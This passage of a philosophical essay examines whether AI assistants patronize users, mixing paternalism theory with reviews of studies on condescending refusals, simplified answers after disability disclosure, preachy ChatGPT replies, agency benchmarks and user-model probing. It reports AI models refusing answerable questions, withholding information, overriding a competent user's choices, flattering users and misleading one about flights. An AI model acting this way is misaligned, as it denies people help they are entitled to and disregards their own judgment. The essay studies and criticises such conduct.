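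A designer could easily build an assistant that behaves like Bob's doctor. If the assistant counts the bookkeeper's wish to decide for herself as just one of her preferences, it treats her will as substantially decisive at most, and it will overrule her whenever the expected loss is large enough. To make her will structurally decisive, the designer would have to let her instruction determine whether the money moves. The assistant could still use its estimate of what is good for her to choose what to tell her beforehand.

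Groll doubts that a right to decide explains every case. He imagines Eleanor, who owns a company and bans trans fats from its cafeteria for her employees' good, although they unanimously oppose the ban. Zella, another owner, introduces the same ban because her employees petitioned for it and persuaded her that it would be good for them. Neither thinks she needs her employees' permission. Groll thinks Eleanor acts wrongly and Zella doesn't, because Eleanor is motivated partly by the expectation that her employees will fail to use good judgment.

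That expectation can be true, but it has to be about someone who is capable of judging well. Carl lacks that capacity, so he can't fail to use it. The assistant fits Groll's description because it knows that the bookkeeper has good judgment and overrules her because it expects her not to use it. But Groll acknowledges that he hasn't explained why this is wrong when the expectation is justified. He calls that a hard question and thinks the answer depends on what makes autonomy valuable.

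### Letting someone make a mistake

Someone who foresees a disaster and lets it happen doesn't seem very caring. According to Cofnas's *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum*, Sarah Conly sees no compelling reason to let people bring disaster on themselves, so she thinks that steering them toward better choices isn't enough and that coercion is sometimes right. On this view, an assistant that transfers £30,000 to a bakery it expects to struggle has failed the bookkeeper, however politely it respected her wishes.

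Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes a more worrying case. Fatima's doctors have told her that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs to the loud concerts she loves. She has ignored them, and tonight she wants to go to another one. A friend who hid her car keys might well save her hearing. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) explains that, for Groll, such interference infringes a competent adult's right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for her own good, but argues that he has identified the wrong right. Whichever right it is, a friend who respected it and watched Fatima go deaf could still seem heartless.

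But the assistant can respect a decision and still argue against it. Groll notes that Bob's doctor may still try to change his mind. Philip Pettit holds that respect involves a firm commitment to giving people reasons rather than using whatever method would change their minds. The assistant can tell the bookkeeper that four in ten bakeries like this one fail, show her where the figure comes from, and say bluntly that she trusts relatives too easily. It can suggest lending £10,000 now and the rest after she has seen six months of accounts. This may protect her better than a refusal would, since she could respond to a refusal by going straight to another bank.

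If she accepts all the facts and still wants to lend, it is less obvious that she is making a mistake. She may prefer a four-in-ten chance of losing the money to being the aunt who said no. The better the assistant's evidence, the more likely she is to accept the facts, and the more any remaining disagreement will be about what matters to her. But people do sometimes refuse to believe good evidence, and Fatima may agree that earplugs are sensible and still not wear them.

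In such cases, deferring to people can leave them worse off. People accept this with friends. Someone who thinks a friend's marriage will fail may say so, drive him to the wedding anyway, and give him a place to stay if the marriage ends. Few would call that uncaring. Conly's argument is stronger when a loss would be permanent and leave the person with few choices. If the bookkeeper were about to sign away her house and pension in one afternoon, many people would forgive an assistant that openly held the transfer until the next morning. They would be less forgiving if it still refused after she had slept on it and repeated her instruction.

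Fatima's friend has better options than hiding the keys. She can offer Fatima a spare pair of earplugs at the door. She can also ask her beforehand how insistent to be. If Fatima tells her not to take no for an answer, the friend can nag her all evening without overruling her.

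## Do today's AI systems patronize people?

AI systems have written patronizing things to people, but it is much harder to say how often. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, collected some of the crudest examples. They tested three models of the time (OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from science exams and 817 built around common misconceptions. Before each question, they inserted a short biography of the user, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. For comparison, the models also answered with no biography.

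When a model declined to choose an answer, the researchers read its reply and marked any condescending, patronizing or mocking language. They found such language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users and less than 1% of the other models' refusals. One reply read, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" Others imitated broken English.

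The researchers annotated only refusals, so 43.74% is the share of Claude's refusals to less educated users that were condescending, not of all its answers. Claude refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.61% of questions with no biography. If 43.74% of the refusals to these users were condescending, about one in twenty of their science questions got a condescending reply, which is still far too many.

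In one of the politer refusals, Claude explained that the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude often answered the same question correctly when the biography described someone else, so it was withholding information it could have given. This resembles the case of Galley's professor, who kept his evidence on vaccines from a waitress because he had decided she couldn't weigh it. Claude also refused to discuss topics including nuclear power, weapons and female health with less educated users from Iran or Russia. Suspicion might explain the refusals about nuclear power and weapons, but hardly those about female health.

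All three models also gave less accurate answers about common misconceptions when the user had little education or wasn't a native speaker. A wrong answer isn't patronizing in itself. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers during training, if they know little about the topic, may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. The behavior of a model trained that way would be closer to flattery than to condescension.

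The biographies partly caused the worst replies. A language model wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that such models tend to caricature the people they describe. Few real users start a conversation by describing their village, but an assistant with a memory can gather the same facts over months of conversation, and the user may not know which of them affect its answers.

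### After someone mentions a disability

People often mention a disability because they want help with a screen reader or with captions for a meeting. Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, tested whether this makes a model's later answers less technical. They collected 500 questions, fifty in each of ten fields from physics to sports, with the hardest at graduate level. They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. Each model answered every question on its own and then again after each of 26 disclosures of a disability, giving 65,000 pairs of answers.

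Ten of the disclosures were single sentences before the question, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." The other sixteen were requests for practical help, which the model dealt with before the user asked the technical question. Most of the disabilities give no reason to simplify the answer. A blind physicist, for example, may need the same equations in a format that her screen reader can handle.

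In one example, a user asked for a derivation of the Black-Scholes equation, which is used to price financial options. Without any earlier question, the model derived it step by step. When the user had first asked how to make a screen reader announce code correctly, the model gave no equations. It compared an option to an insurance policy and offered to go through the mathematics if the user wanted, although she had already asked for it. Upadhyay and colleagues call this burden an "inclusion tax", because disabled users have to ask twice, hide their disability or accept a worse answer. This doesn't always happen. After helping a user who codes by voice, a model explained how a blood-pressure drug works without leaving out any technical detail.

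The researchers measured lost content with a score from 0 to 1:

content loss = 0.45 × notation lost + 0.30 × rigorous points lost + 0.15 × technical terms lost + 0.10 × reasoning words lost

Reasoning words are connectives such as "therefore" and "hence". Content loss averaged 0.340 out of 1. Physics answers lost the most content (0.532), followed by mathematics (0.480), while medicine lost the least (0.208). A separate score for tone averaged only 0.062 out of 1. It counted analogies, simplifying phrases, remarks that doubted the user's ability, uses of "you" and new offers to adjust the level. If these scores are right, most of the harm is in what the answers leave out, and a search for patronizing phrases would miss it.

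But the content score has a serious flaw, because most of its parts cannot fall below zero. For example, the researchers calculate lost notation as:

notation lost = max(0, 1 − density after disclosure ÷ density without it)

Suppose someone asks a model the same question many times and never mentions a disability. Half of the later answers have 30% less notation than the first answer, and half have 30% more. The average amount of notation hasn't changed, but the average "loss" is 0.15, because the answers with less notation score 0.30 and those with more score 0.

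Models do vary like this, and Upadhyay and colleagues took only one answer per condition. They therefore couldn't compare two answers to the plain question, and nobody can tell how much of the 0.340 is ordinary variation. The disclosure would account for only about 0.09 if two plain answers typically scored 0.25 against each other, but for most of the 0.340 if they scored 0.05. The researchers report that the margin of error, 0.301 to 0.387, excludes zero, but a score that can't be negative will average above zero whenever answers vary at all. Nearly every part of the tone score has the same problem.

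The measure of rigorous points has a related weakness. A program checks whether each rigorous sentence in the plain answer has a close match in the answer that followed the disclosure, so an answer that proved the same theorem by a different route would lose points. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that any weakness in the program affects both answers and largely cancels out, but the program makes only one comparison, in one direction, so there is nothing to cancel. Their figures for this measure are also hard to reconcile. The overall average is 0.695, but nine of the ten fields average 0.643 or lower, and the tenth, art, averages 0.706.

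The conversations about accessibility made more difference than the single sentences did. This might be because a practical request makes a model more protective, or because any earlier conversation changes the next answer. The researchers can't tell which, because the plain questions came with no earlier conversation. They would have needed to test an unrelated chat, such as one about a jammed printer, which might also make a model's next answer more casual.

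Some of the evidence avoids the first problem. The estimated reading level fell from 12.7 school grades to 11.8, but it could just as easily have risen. Ordinary variation wouldn't explain this small change well. The human ratings could also have gone either way. A hundred students and professionals made 300 comparisons without knowing which answer had followed a disclosure. They judged that the answer without a disclosure gave better access to the requested knowledge in 82.4% of comparisons, and preferred the other answer in 3.6%. If those comparisons were a fair sample of the 65,000 pairs, this is good evidence that disclosure makes answers worse. The raters qualified by knowing the subjects, so their preferences don't show how disabled users would feel about such answers.

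Comparing types of disability is also informative, because ordinary variation should affect them all about equally. Disclosing autism, ADHD or dyslexia shifted the tone by 0.029 more than disclosing a sensory or motor disability did, while the difference in content was too small to be reliable. But in some of those disclosures the user had asked for small steps or literal instructions, so a gentler style may have been a reasonable response. The tone score also counts phrases such as "Tell me your background" as signs of infantilizing. When an assistant isn't sure how much someone knows, asking is often better than guessing, but it would count against the assistant under this score.

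Upadhyay and colleagues also tested five commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 66 combinations of question and disclosure, chosen because the open-weight models had scored badly on similar ones. Of the 30 worst results, 10 followed a disclosure of deafness, 8 an intellectual disability and only 2 blindness. Commercial models can therefore score badly too, but how often they do is unknown because the combinations were hand-picked. More than half of the 30 were answers about art, and several of these were scored as having lost all their formal notation, although answers about art usually have little to begin with.

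The researchers suggest telling models to adapt the format for a disabled user but to keep the technical depth unless the user asks for less. That seems right whatever the true size of the effect. They suspect, but didn't test, that models learn to simplify from texts about accessibility, many of which are in plain language, and from raters who find a simplified answer more considerate.

### "You're not broken"

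OpenAI has acknowledged a more familiar kind of patronizing. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its March 3 announcement of an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, described users' complaints about the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant. That model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, could sound preachy or too cautious, and made unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. OpenAI admitted that the tone could be "cringe" and said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

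The announcement compares the two models' answers to someone who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant first told the user, "you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then discussed the city's dating scene at length and added that none of this made the user unlovable. The user hadn't suggested either. Like the assistant that told the bookkeeper it could tell she was anxious, the model treated an ordinary message as a sign of distress. On the expressive account, the reassurance is insulting because it implies that the user might be broken or unlovable.

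OpenAI says the new model, GPT-5.3 Instant, gets straight to the answer without that statement, but this is only partly true of OpenAI's own example. The model began by saying that many people, including smart and attractive ones, struggle with dating in San Francisco, and that this usually isn't because something is wrong with them. Later it told the user that they might not be the problem. The opening is still less presumptuous than before because it describes people in general rather than diagnosing the user.

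The new answer also uses more of what the model has supposedly learned about the user. It describes what they tend to want in relationships, "based on how you talk", and mentions that they are moving to New York soon. If the user had told ChatGPT about the move, mentioning it is useful, because the answer then suggests that dating may be easier there. The claim about what they want in relationships is riskier, because a model that has dropped its stock reassurances could still patronize people by telling them what they really want.

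The other example is a request for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant replied that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range, because that could make a weapon more effective. It listed safe alternatives, such as fictional numbers or a simulator for a game, and gave some textbook formulas. It then asked whether the question was for a story, for learning physics or for real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow, the arrow, the distance and the wind. It calculated that an arrow leaving the bow at 300 feet per second would travel about 845 meters without air resistance, and noted that real arrows reach 200 to 350 meters at most.

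The archer has reason to be annoyed with the first answer, but it isn't paternalistic, because it was meant to protect other people. It showed distrust of his intentions but didn't suggest that he was too dim to follow the calculation. Users may call both replies preachy, but the complaints are different. To satisfy the archer, OpenAI has to accept a slightly higher risk that someone gets hurt, whereas it could drop "you're not broken" without endangering anyone, as long as the user really is all right.

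In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using software that summarized them so the researchers didn't have to read users' messages. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as abuse, suicidal thoughts or several crises at once. They argue that when someone is in an acute crisis, an assistant should put immediate safety before supporting their independence. For example, "Take a breath" might help someone having a panic attack.

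Such users are a small minority, so even a perceptive model would soothe many people who don't need it. Suppose a model handles 300,000 conversations, of which 1,000 involve someone in severe difficulty. It recognizes 90% of those and wrongly suspects distress in 5% of the rest. It would comfort 900 people who needed it and 14,950 who didn't, or about 17 needless reassurances for every useful one. These error rates are invented, but they illustrate why a developer that worries about the few users in severe difficulty may end up annoying many others.

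A developer can make the model less annoying without ignoring anyone in danger, because how annoying it is depends on how it responds to signs of distress. The model could answer the question and add a short line asking whether the person is all right. Someone who is fine can easily ignore that line, but would find it much harder to ignore a refusal or three paragraphs of comfort before the answer.

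OpenAI's announcement is good evidence that users complained and that the company took the complaints seriously, but weaker evidence that the problem has gone away. OpenAI picked the examples itself, and while it gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors, it doesn't say how much less often the new model refuses harmless questions or moralizes. It also says users can adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm in the settings, which lets them decide how much comforting they want.

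### Whose values, and whose decision?

An assistant can be polite and still boss people around. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models support people's ability to shape their own lives. The newest models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, were from 2025. One language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviors. Another graded the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

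| Behavior | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Going along with a user's unusual values | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement, even unasked | 39.6 |
| Defer important decisions | Declining to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2 |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a user who has asked not to be told the answer | 33.5 |
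| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner, adviser or friend | 33.0 |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2 |

The value manipulation test is the most relevant to patronizing. Its imaginary users care about something odd, such as palindromes, and have to give up something conventional, such as money, to get it. Suppose the bookkeeper wants to keep her savings in an account whose number reads the same backwards, though another bank pays more interest. An assistant might reasonably mention the lost interest once. If it then keeps steering her toward the other bank, it is treating her preference as a mistake to correct. Anthropic's models scored 25.1% on this test, the lowest of any developer, while Meta's scored 56.2%.

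Yet Anthropic's models had the best overall results and were the most likely to leave major decisions to the user, scoring 59.5% on that test, compared with 26.1% for OpenAI's models and 17.8% for xAI's. So the models most likely to leave a decision to the user were also the most likely to argue with an eccentric reason for making it. A developer can't assume that fixing one of these habits will fix the other.

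It is also debatable whether a high score for deferring decisions is good. In this test, the user asks the assistant to make the decision, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason for wanting help, such as stress. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people shouldn't rely on current assistants for consequential decisions after a single message. That assumption is sensible when the assistant knows almost nothing about the user's job or family. But someone who asks for an opinion and is told to look within herself may well feel patronized. Typically, the assistant hesitated to decide but then recommended a course of action. That seems a decent way to treat an adult who has asked, but it would probably lose points on this test.

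In the test of learning, most models made the opposite mistake. In one example, a student wants help understanding why a statistical measure falls as she adds variables, and asks the assistant not to explain it directly. The models typically gave a detailed explanation and then stated the answer. In Nadler's terms, she asked for autonomy-oriented help and got dependency-oriented help. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train models to answer questions correctly. If so, the models would have told a professor the answer too, so the student has less reason to take it personally.

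Twelve of the older models scored below 10% on asking clarifying questions, while the newer GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%. This is encouraging, since asking people what they want is one of the simplest ways to avoid underestimating them. But Sturgeon and colleagues point out that an experienced user may know her request is ambiguous and prefer the assistant to make its best guess.

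When a message contained a false statement, most of the models neither repeated nor corrected it. An assistant that stays silent to avoid embarrassing someone patronizes her in the way described earlier, by sparing her a disagreement. But the users in this test hadn't asked for anything, and the models may have been responding to the rest of the message.

People disagree about what good treatment looks like, which makes any such score uncertain. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to grade 900 of the replies. Agreement between each person's grades and the average of the other people's was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The grading model did better, at 0.58, but it was predicting an average that few individuals shared. The annotators who looked for patronizing language in news stories also had trouble agreeing.

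The more recent *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations with teenagers and adults. The models showed desirable behavior in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided harmful behavior in 53.1%. These totals cover topics from privacy to career advice, so they are too broad to settle whether the models are condescending. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also ask where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins.

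One well-meant standard for how models should support learning could make them more patronizing. It counts guiding a student toward her own solution as beneficial, and completing the task for her without any instruction as harmful. This makes sense for a teenager preparing for an exam, but if a developer applied it to everyone, a bookkeeper who asked for a finished schedule would get a lesson instead.

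### Asking to be told what to do

Many of the people in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude wanted direction. Some asked what to write to someone they were dating, pasted in the reply, and asked what to write next, sometimes more than fifty times in one conversation. Others asked Claude to judge whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves had behaved badly, and one user asked whether to shower or eat first. A few called Claude "Master", told it "you know better than me" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

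The study calls an interaction disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. The researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

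Users seemed to like these conversations. Claude's users can leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three types. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, such cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

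These ratings are limited evidence of what people want. Most users never leave one, those who do may not be typical, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The researchers also couldn't show the same users a less directive reply and ask which they preferred.

The ratings suggest that approval is a poor test of respectful treatment. People who came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed also gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't think anything had gone wrong. Patronizing praise can be just as pleasant to receive, especially for someone who doesn't notice what it implies. But the ratings don't show that people enjoy being patronized. Someone who asks for a breakup message and gets one hasn't had a choice taken from her, and the assistant needn't have a low opinion of her writing.

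Approval matters because it affects how companies train their models. Developers now often use examples generated from their written rules for a model's behavior, but according to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback still plays a central part. Companies commonly use it to build a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would like best. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to lead Claude to take charge of people's lives. When they used it to choose among as many as 32 replies, the share of disempowering replies didn't change much. So training an assistant with this preference model wouldn't make it much more or less likely to disempower people.

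Holding back can also seem patronizing. In that test, a reply could avoid being disempowering by refusing, asking for the user's consent or directing her back to her own values. Suppose the bookkeeper asks whether her sister was unkind to call the bakery a vanity project. If the assistant asks what kindness means to her, it avoids influencing her judgment, but she may reasonably feel that it is avoiding her question. She asked for an opinion, as she might ask a friend, and she is capable of rejecting it.

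Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't always harmful, and that adults sometimes choose to do it. One request for an opinion is very different from months of asking permission to shower. In the second case, an assistant has good reason to bring up the pattern and ask whether the person has anyone else to talk to, and it can still answer the question. Refusing to answer until the person showed more independence would be treating them like a child for their own good, which conflicts with the aim of making them more independent.

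Users' regret may be a better guide than their approval to whether an AI has patronized them. In about fifty cases, users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and often regretted it immediately. Some told Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Conversations like these got fewer thumbs-up than average. Claude had supplied the words the users asked for, without any sign of condescension, but they still felt that someone else had spoken for them. Many would probably have given the drafts a thumbs-up if they had rated them before sending them.

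## Can a system be patronizing without an attitude toward anyone?

Researchers can count condescending replies without knowing whether the system that wrote them has any opinion of its readers. The bookkeeper once got a single monthly figure instead of the full repayment table, with a note that this was all she needed to worry about. The note would be patronizing if a bank clerk had written it. If a language model wrote it, the model may have no opinion of her. In that case, perhaps the note only seems patronizing, or perhaps the company that built the model has patronized her. It is also possible that the model has a low opinion of her, in whatever sense a machine can have one.

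### Can something disrespect people if it can't respect them?

The argument that a machine can only seem patronizing runs as follows:

1. To patronize someone is to fail to respect her.
2. Only a being that is capable of respecting people can fail to respect them.
3. Respecting people requires moral and rational attitudes.
4. Today's AI systems have no such attitudes.
5. So today's AI systems can't patronize anyone, whatever their replies sound like.

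Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, defend most of the claims this argument depends on, though they don't discuss patronizing itself. They rely on Stephen Darwall's later work, in which people's dignity includes the authority to make demands on one another. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, she can tell him to move without having to persuade him that moving would make the world better. He respects her by moving and apologizing or, if he thinks a demand is unjustified, by giving a sincere reason for refusing it.

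Her demand also treats him as someone who can understand and act on it. Van der Rijt and colleagues conclude that this kind of respect makes sense only between beings who can recognize each other's authority, which chatbots can't do. They add that, on the usual view, anything outside the moral community lacks the standing to offend a person's dignity.

They mainly conclude that users offend their own dignity by treating a chatbot as an equal. They compare this to the legend that Caligula tried to make his horse Incitatus a consul and wanted the senators to heed its advice. The senators would have been deferring to an authority that could not recognize theirs. They consider it harmless to ask a chatbot for the weather forecast, but not to ask it to fit more work into the week without neglecting one's family, because that request presupposes that the chatbot has a view about what counts as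 neglect. By the same reasoning, if the bookkeeper argues with the assistant about whether she can read a table, she is defending her competence to something with no standing to question it.

This seems too strict. She could ask for the weekly schedule the way she might consult a book of sample schedules, thinking only that the results are usually good. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that treating a chatbot as a fancy search tool might reduce the problem, but they doubt that people can keep doing so when the software is built to sound human.

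Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, supports the fourth premise with ideas from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, speakers implicitly claim that their words are true, that it is appropriate for them to say those words, and that they are sincere. A clerk who tells the bookkeeper that one figure is all she needs to worry about claims that the other figures don't matter, that it is his place to tell her so, and that he means it. Monti argues that a language model can't make such claims for itself, because it has no experience of the world, no relationships with other people as peers, and no inner life to be sincere about. He thinks a system that could show which sources had shaped its answer would come somewhat closer to a real exchange of reasons. People are able to explain themselves, though they too often do it badly.

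The second premise is open to doubt. A calculator can fail to add correctly without having any attitude toward numbers, because adding is its job. A stone doesn't fail to greet the neighbors, because greeting them isn't its job. Treating customers as competent adults may be part of an assistant's job, in which case it could fail to do so without having any attitude toward them. A defender could reply that such a failure is a defect and not a form of disrespect. That may be right, but the defect is treating a competent person as less able than one should assume, and most people would call that patronizing.

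Fox criticizes "motivational" accounts of paternalism, which identify it by the negative judgment behind an act. If he is right, a machine that makes no such judgment might still be paternalistic.

### Demeaning someone without meaning to

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman thinks people can demean others without intending to. On her view, an act demeans someone if it treats them as less than a moral equal. Whether it does so depends on what the act means in that society, not on what the actor intended or whether the other person feels demeaned. Seating pupils alphabetically at an assembly demeans no one, but a head teacher who seats them by race demeans some of them, even if he only wants to keep order.

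This is close to Cornell's expressive account, but Hellman adds that demeaning someone means putting her down, which takes some power or status. A beggar who sneers at a banker may be as rude as a banker who sneers at a beggar, but he doesn't lower the banker's position. So even if a machine doesn't need an attitude to demean people, it may need some social standing.

A parrot that squawks "silly old woman" can't lower a woman's standing. An assistant has no rank or reputation to set above hers either, but if it works for her bank, it can decide whether her money moves, and other people may take its word over hers because it is usually right. It can then lower her standing when it tells her not to worry about the table. On Hellman's view, a more capable system could therefore be better able to demean people, as long as others defer to it.

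Hellman's theory is about people and institutions, so one might object that the assistant's standing comes only from the bank. That is plausible while the assistant speaks in the bank's name, but less plausible for a system that people consult because of its own record and whose opinion the bank asks for. If the standing does come only from the bank, then on Hellman's view the bookkeeper's complaint is against the bank, not the assistant.

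### Offended or wronged?

In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) judge a system's respectfulness by its behavior and largely set aside whether it has attitudes. They point to research showing that people react socially to machines even when they know better. In one study, participants described self-checkout machines that shamed them in public and a notification that congratulated them on a minor achievement. The participants knew that neither the system nor its designer necessarily meant to offend them, but still tended to say the machine had been rude or patronizing.

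Their list of harms includes condescension, such as giving unnecessary help, and infantilization, such as expressing pity or flattery in a patronizing way. They also describe an app that tells its user, "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" To avoid such harms, a system should support people's sense of autonomy, competence and self-worth. To support competence, it should wait for someone to ask before explaining more, let her choose how difficult the language is, and avoid baby talk unless she requests it.

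Alberts and colleagues base these duties on psychological evidence that people do worse and feel worse when they lack autonomy, competence and connection with others. They also argue that how people feel a system has treated them matters morally in itself. This gives a company a good reason to redesign a checkout machine that embarrasses its customers, whether or not anyone has insulted them. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, observes that people may get frustrated with AI systems that disappoint them, and suggests this may become a problem as systems grow more sophisticated.

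But someone can feel offended when nobody has wronged her. A customer who has just argued with her son may take offense at "Please enter a valid date", though the website shows the same message to everyone who mistypes. Someone can also be wronged without feeling offended. When the assistant raised the interest rate on the bookkeeper's loan and labeled the figures "standard terms", she had no reason to be annoyed because she didn't know about the increase.

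Relying too much on people's feelings would miss the second kind of case. An assistant could satisfy the bookkeeper's need to feel competent by praising everything she does, and she might enjoy it. Alberts and colleagues could still object that it should tell her about anything relevant to her choices, which is one of the duties they propose for assistants. But her feelings can't easily justify that duty if she would feel better not knowing. The duty seems to depend on what an assistant owes her as a person who makes her own decisions, which brings back the philosophical question about respect that their approach was partly meant to avoid.

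If machines only seem patronizing, users may be offended by a machine that hasn't wronged them, though the people who built it might have.

### Patronizing people through a machine

Suppose a bank has a form that requires customers over seventy to get a relative's signature confirming that they understand a transaction. The clerk who hands it over thinks it is ridiculous, and the paper thinks nothing at all, yet older customers can fairly say that the bank patronizes them. The same argument applies to an assistant:

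1. A company shapes how its assistant treats people through training, instructions and the faults it leaves uncorrected.
2. The people who make these choices can disrespect users or be careless about what they are able to do.
3. An organization can patronize people through a procedure, even if whoever or whatever carries it out has no attitude toward them.
4. So if an assistant talks down to people because of such disrespect or carelessness, the company patronizes them.

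Alberts and colleagues report that Babushkina thinks robots can be respectful or disrespectful only by revealing the attitudes of the people behind them. They object that designers can't fully control what a language model writes, and that its apparent intelligence may make users feel disrespected whatever anyone intended.

The first objection succeeds only if a company must choose the offensive words to be responsible for them. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a park is responsible for its bites, even though he didn't choose whom it would bite. A company may not be at fault for the first patronizing note if nobody could have foreseen it, but it has much less excuse for the thousandth, after people have complained.

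It is harder to explain how the company could have wronged the bookkeeper in particular, when nobody there has heard of her. On Connelly's account, people patronize someone only if they underestimate her partly because they fail to attend to her as an agent. The company could perhaps do this to a whole group, for example if its staff assumed that retired people dislike tables, without asking any, and trained the assistant accordingly. But suppose they tested the assistant carefully with hundreds of retired people, and it still misjudged the bookkeeper because of something odd in the way she writes. The company would then have a faulty product, but it wouldn't have been careless about her. So if only makers can patronize people through machines, nobody would have patronized her.

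Distance may also make a company's rules less insulting. *Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner 2023) argues that the distance between a state and its citizens gives state paternalism an advantage over paternalism between individuals. Turner denies Quong's claim that the state diminishes a person's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgment about her capacities. General laws don't distinguish so finely between people, so they are less likely to stigmatize anyone, and they don't create a troubling dynamic with the person they restrict.

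A bank that holds every large transfer for a day has this advantage. An assistant that decides whose transfer to hold by estimating how good each customer's judgment is doesn't, because the company sets the policy without knowing the individual customers, but the assistant applies it using details about them that a legislator would never see. Turner also thinks that paternalistic policies may give people reason to worry that policymakers are contemptuous or feel superior. Users could have the same worry about whoever decided that an assistant should keep things simple for people over seventy.

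### What would a machine's own judgment be?

The remaining possibility is that the assistant itself patronizes the bookkeeper. The argument for this depends on what it takes to have an attitude:

1. A person patronizes someone by treating her in accordance with a carelessly low estimate of her abilities.
2. What makes something an estimate is what it does, including how it responds to evidence and guides behavior. It doesn't have to come with a feeling or exist in a brain.
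3. An AI system could have a state that does this.
4. So an AI system could patronize someone in its own right.

The first premise is roughly Connelly's account, and van der Rijt and colleagues would most likely reject the second. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, make a similar assumption about a modest kind of agency. Following the philosopher Christian List, they count something as a minimal agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that work like goals, and the capacity to act on both. They think many existing systems qualify. Toddlers and many animals also qualify, though, and it is at least debatable whether either can be blameworthy. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte go further and argue that an AI system's conduct can show "quality of will", which roughly means how much it cares about others, and that the system can be blameworthy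 for it.

Before we can tell whether a language model could meet Connelly's three conditions, we have to decide what counts as its judgment of someone. A patronizing sentence isn't enough, because the model might be writing lines for a snobbish character in a play. Its representation of the user is a better candidate, if that representation affects its answers on many subjects.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They used language models to write 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and users with an assigned age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They then added an unfinished sentence from the chatbot to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's inner state at that point, which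 is a list of 5,120 numbers at each layer of the network.

A simple program called a linear probe learned to read the user's assigned category from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of numbers, θ is the list of weights, and σ is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The probes were generally more accurate in later layers, which suggests that they weren't simply picking up the original wording.

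The researchers then changed the user model to see whether the answers would change. They trained a second set of probes on the model's state at the end of the user's message. They took a direction v from each probe and added 8v to the model's state in ten layers while it was writing. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and got two answers to each under opposite settings. They then had GPT-4 match the answers to the settings, which it would get right about half the time by guessing.

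| Attribute | Invented conversations | Best accuracy in reading it | Pairs of answers GPT-4 matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4,000 | 98% | 30 of 30 |
| Gender | 2,400 | 94% | 28 of 30 |
| Education | 4,500 | 96% | 30 of 30 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3,000 | 97% | 29 of 30 |

Some of the changes were more serious. When the researchers asked about getting to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. A real user might have booked a connecting flight and had no reason to feel offended, even though the model had misled her about her options.

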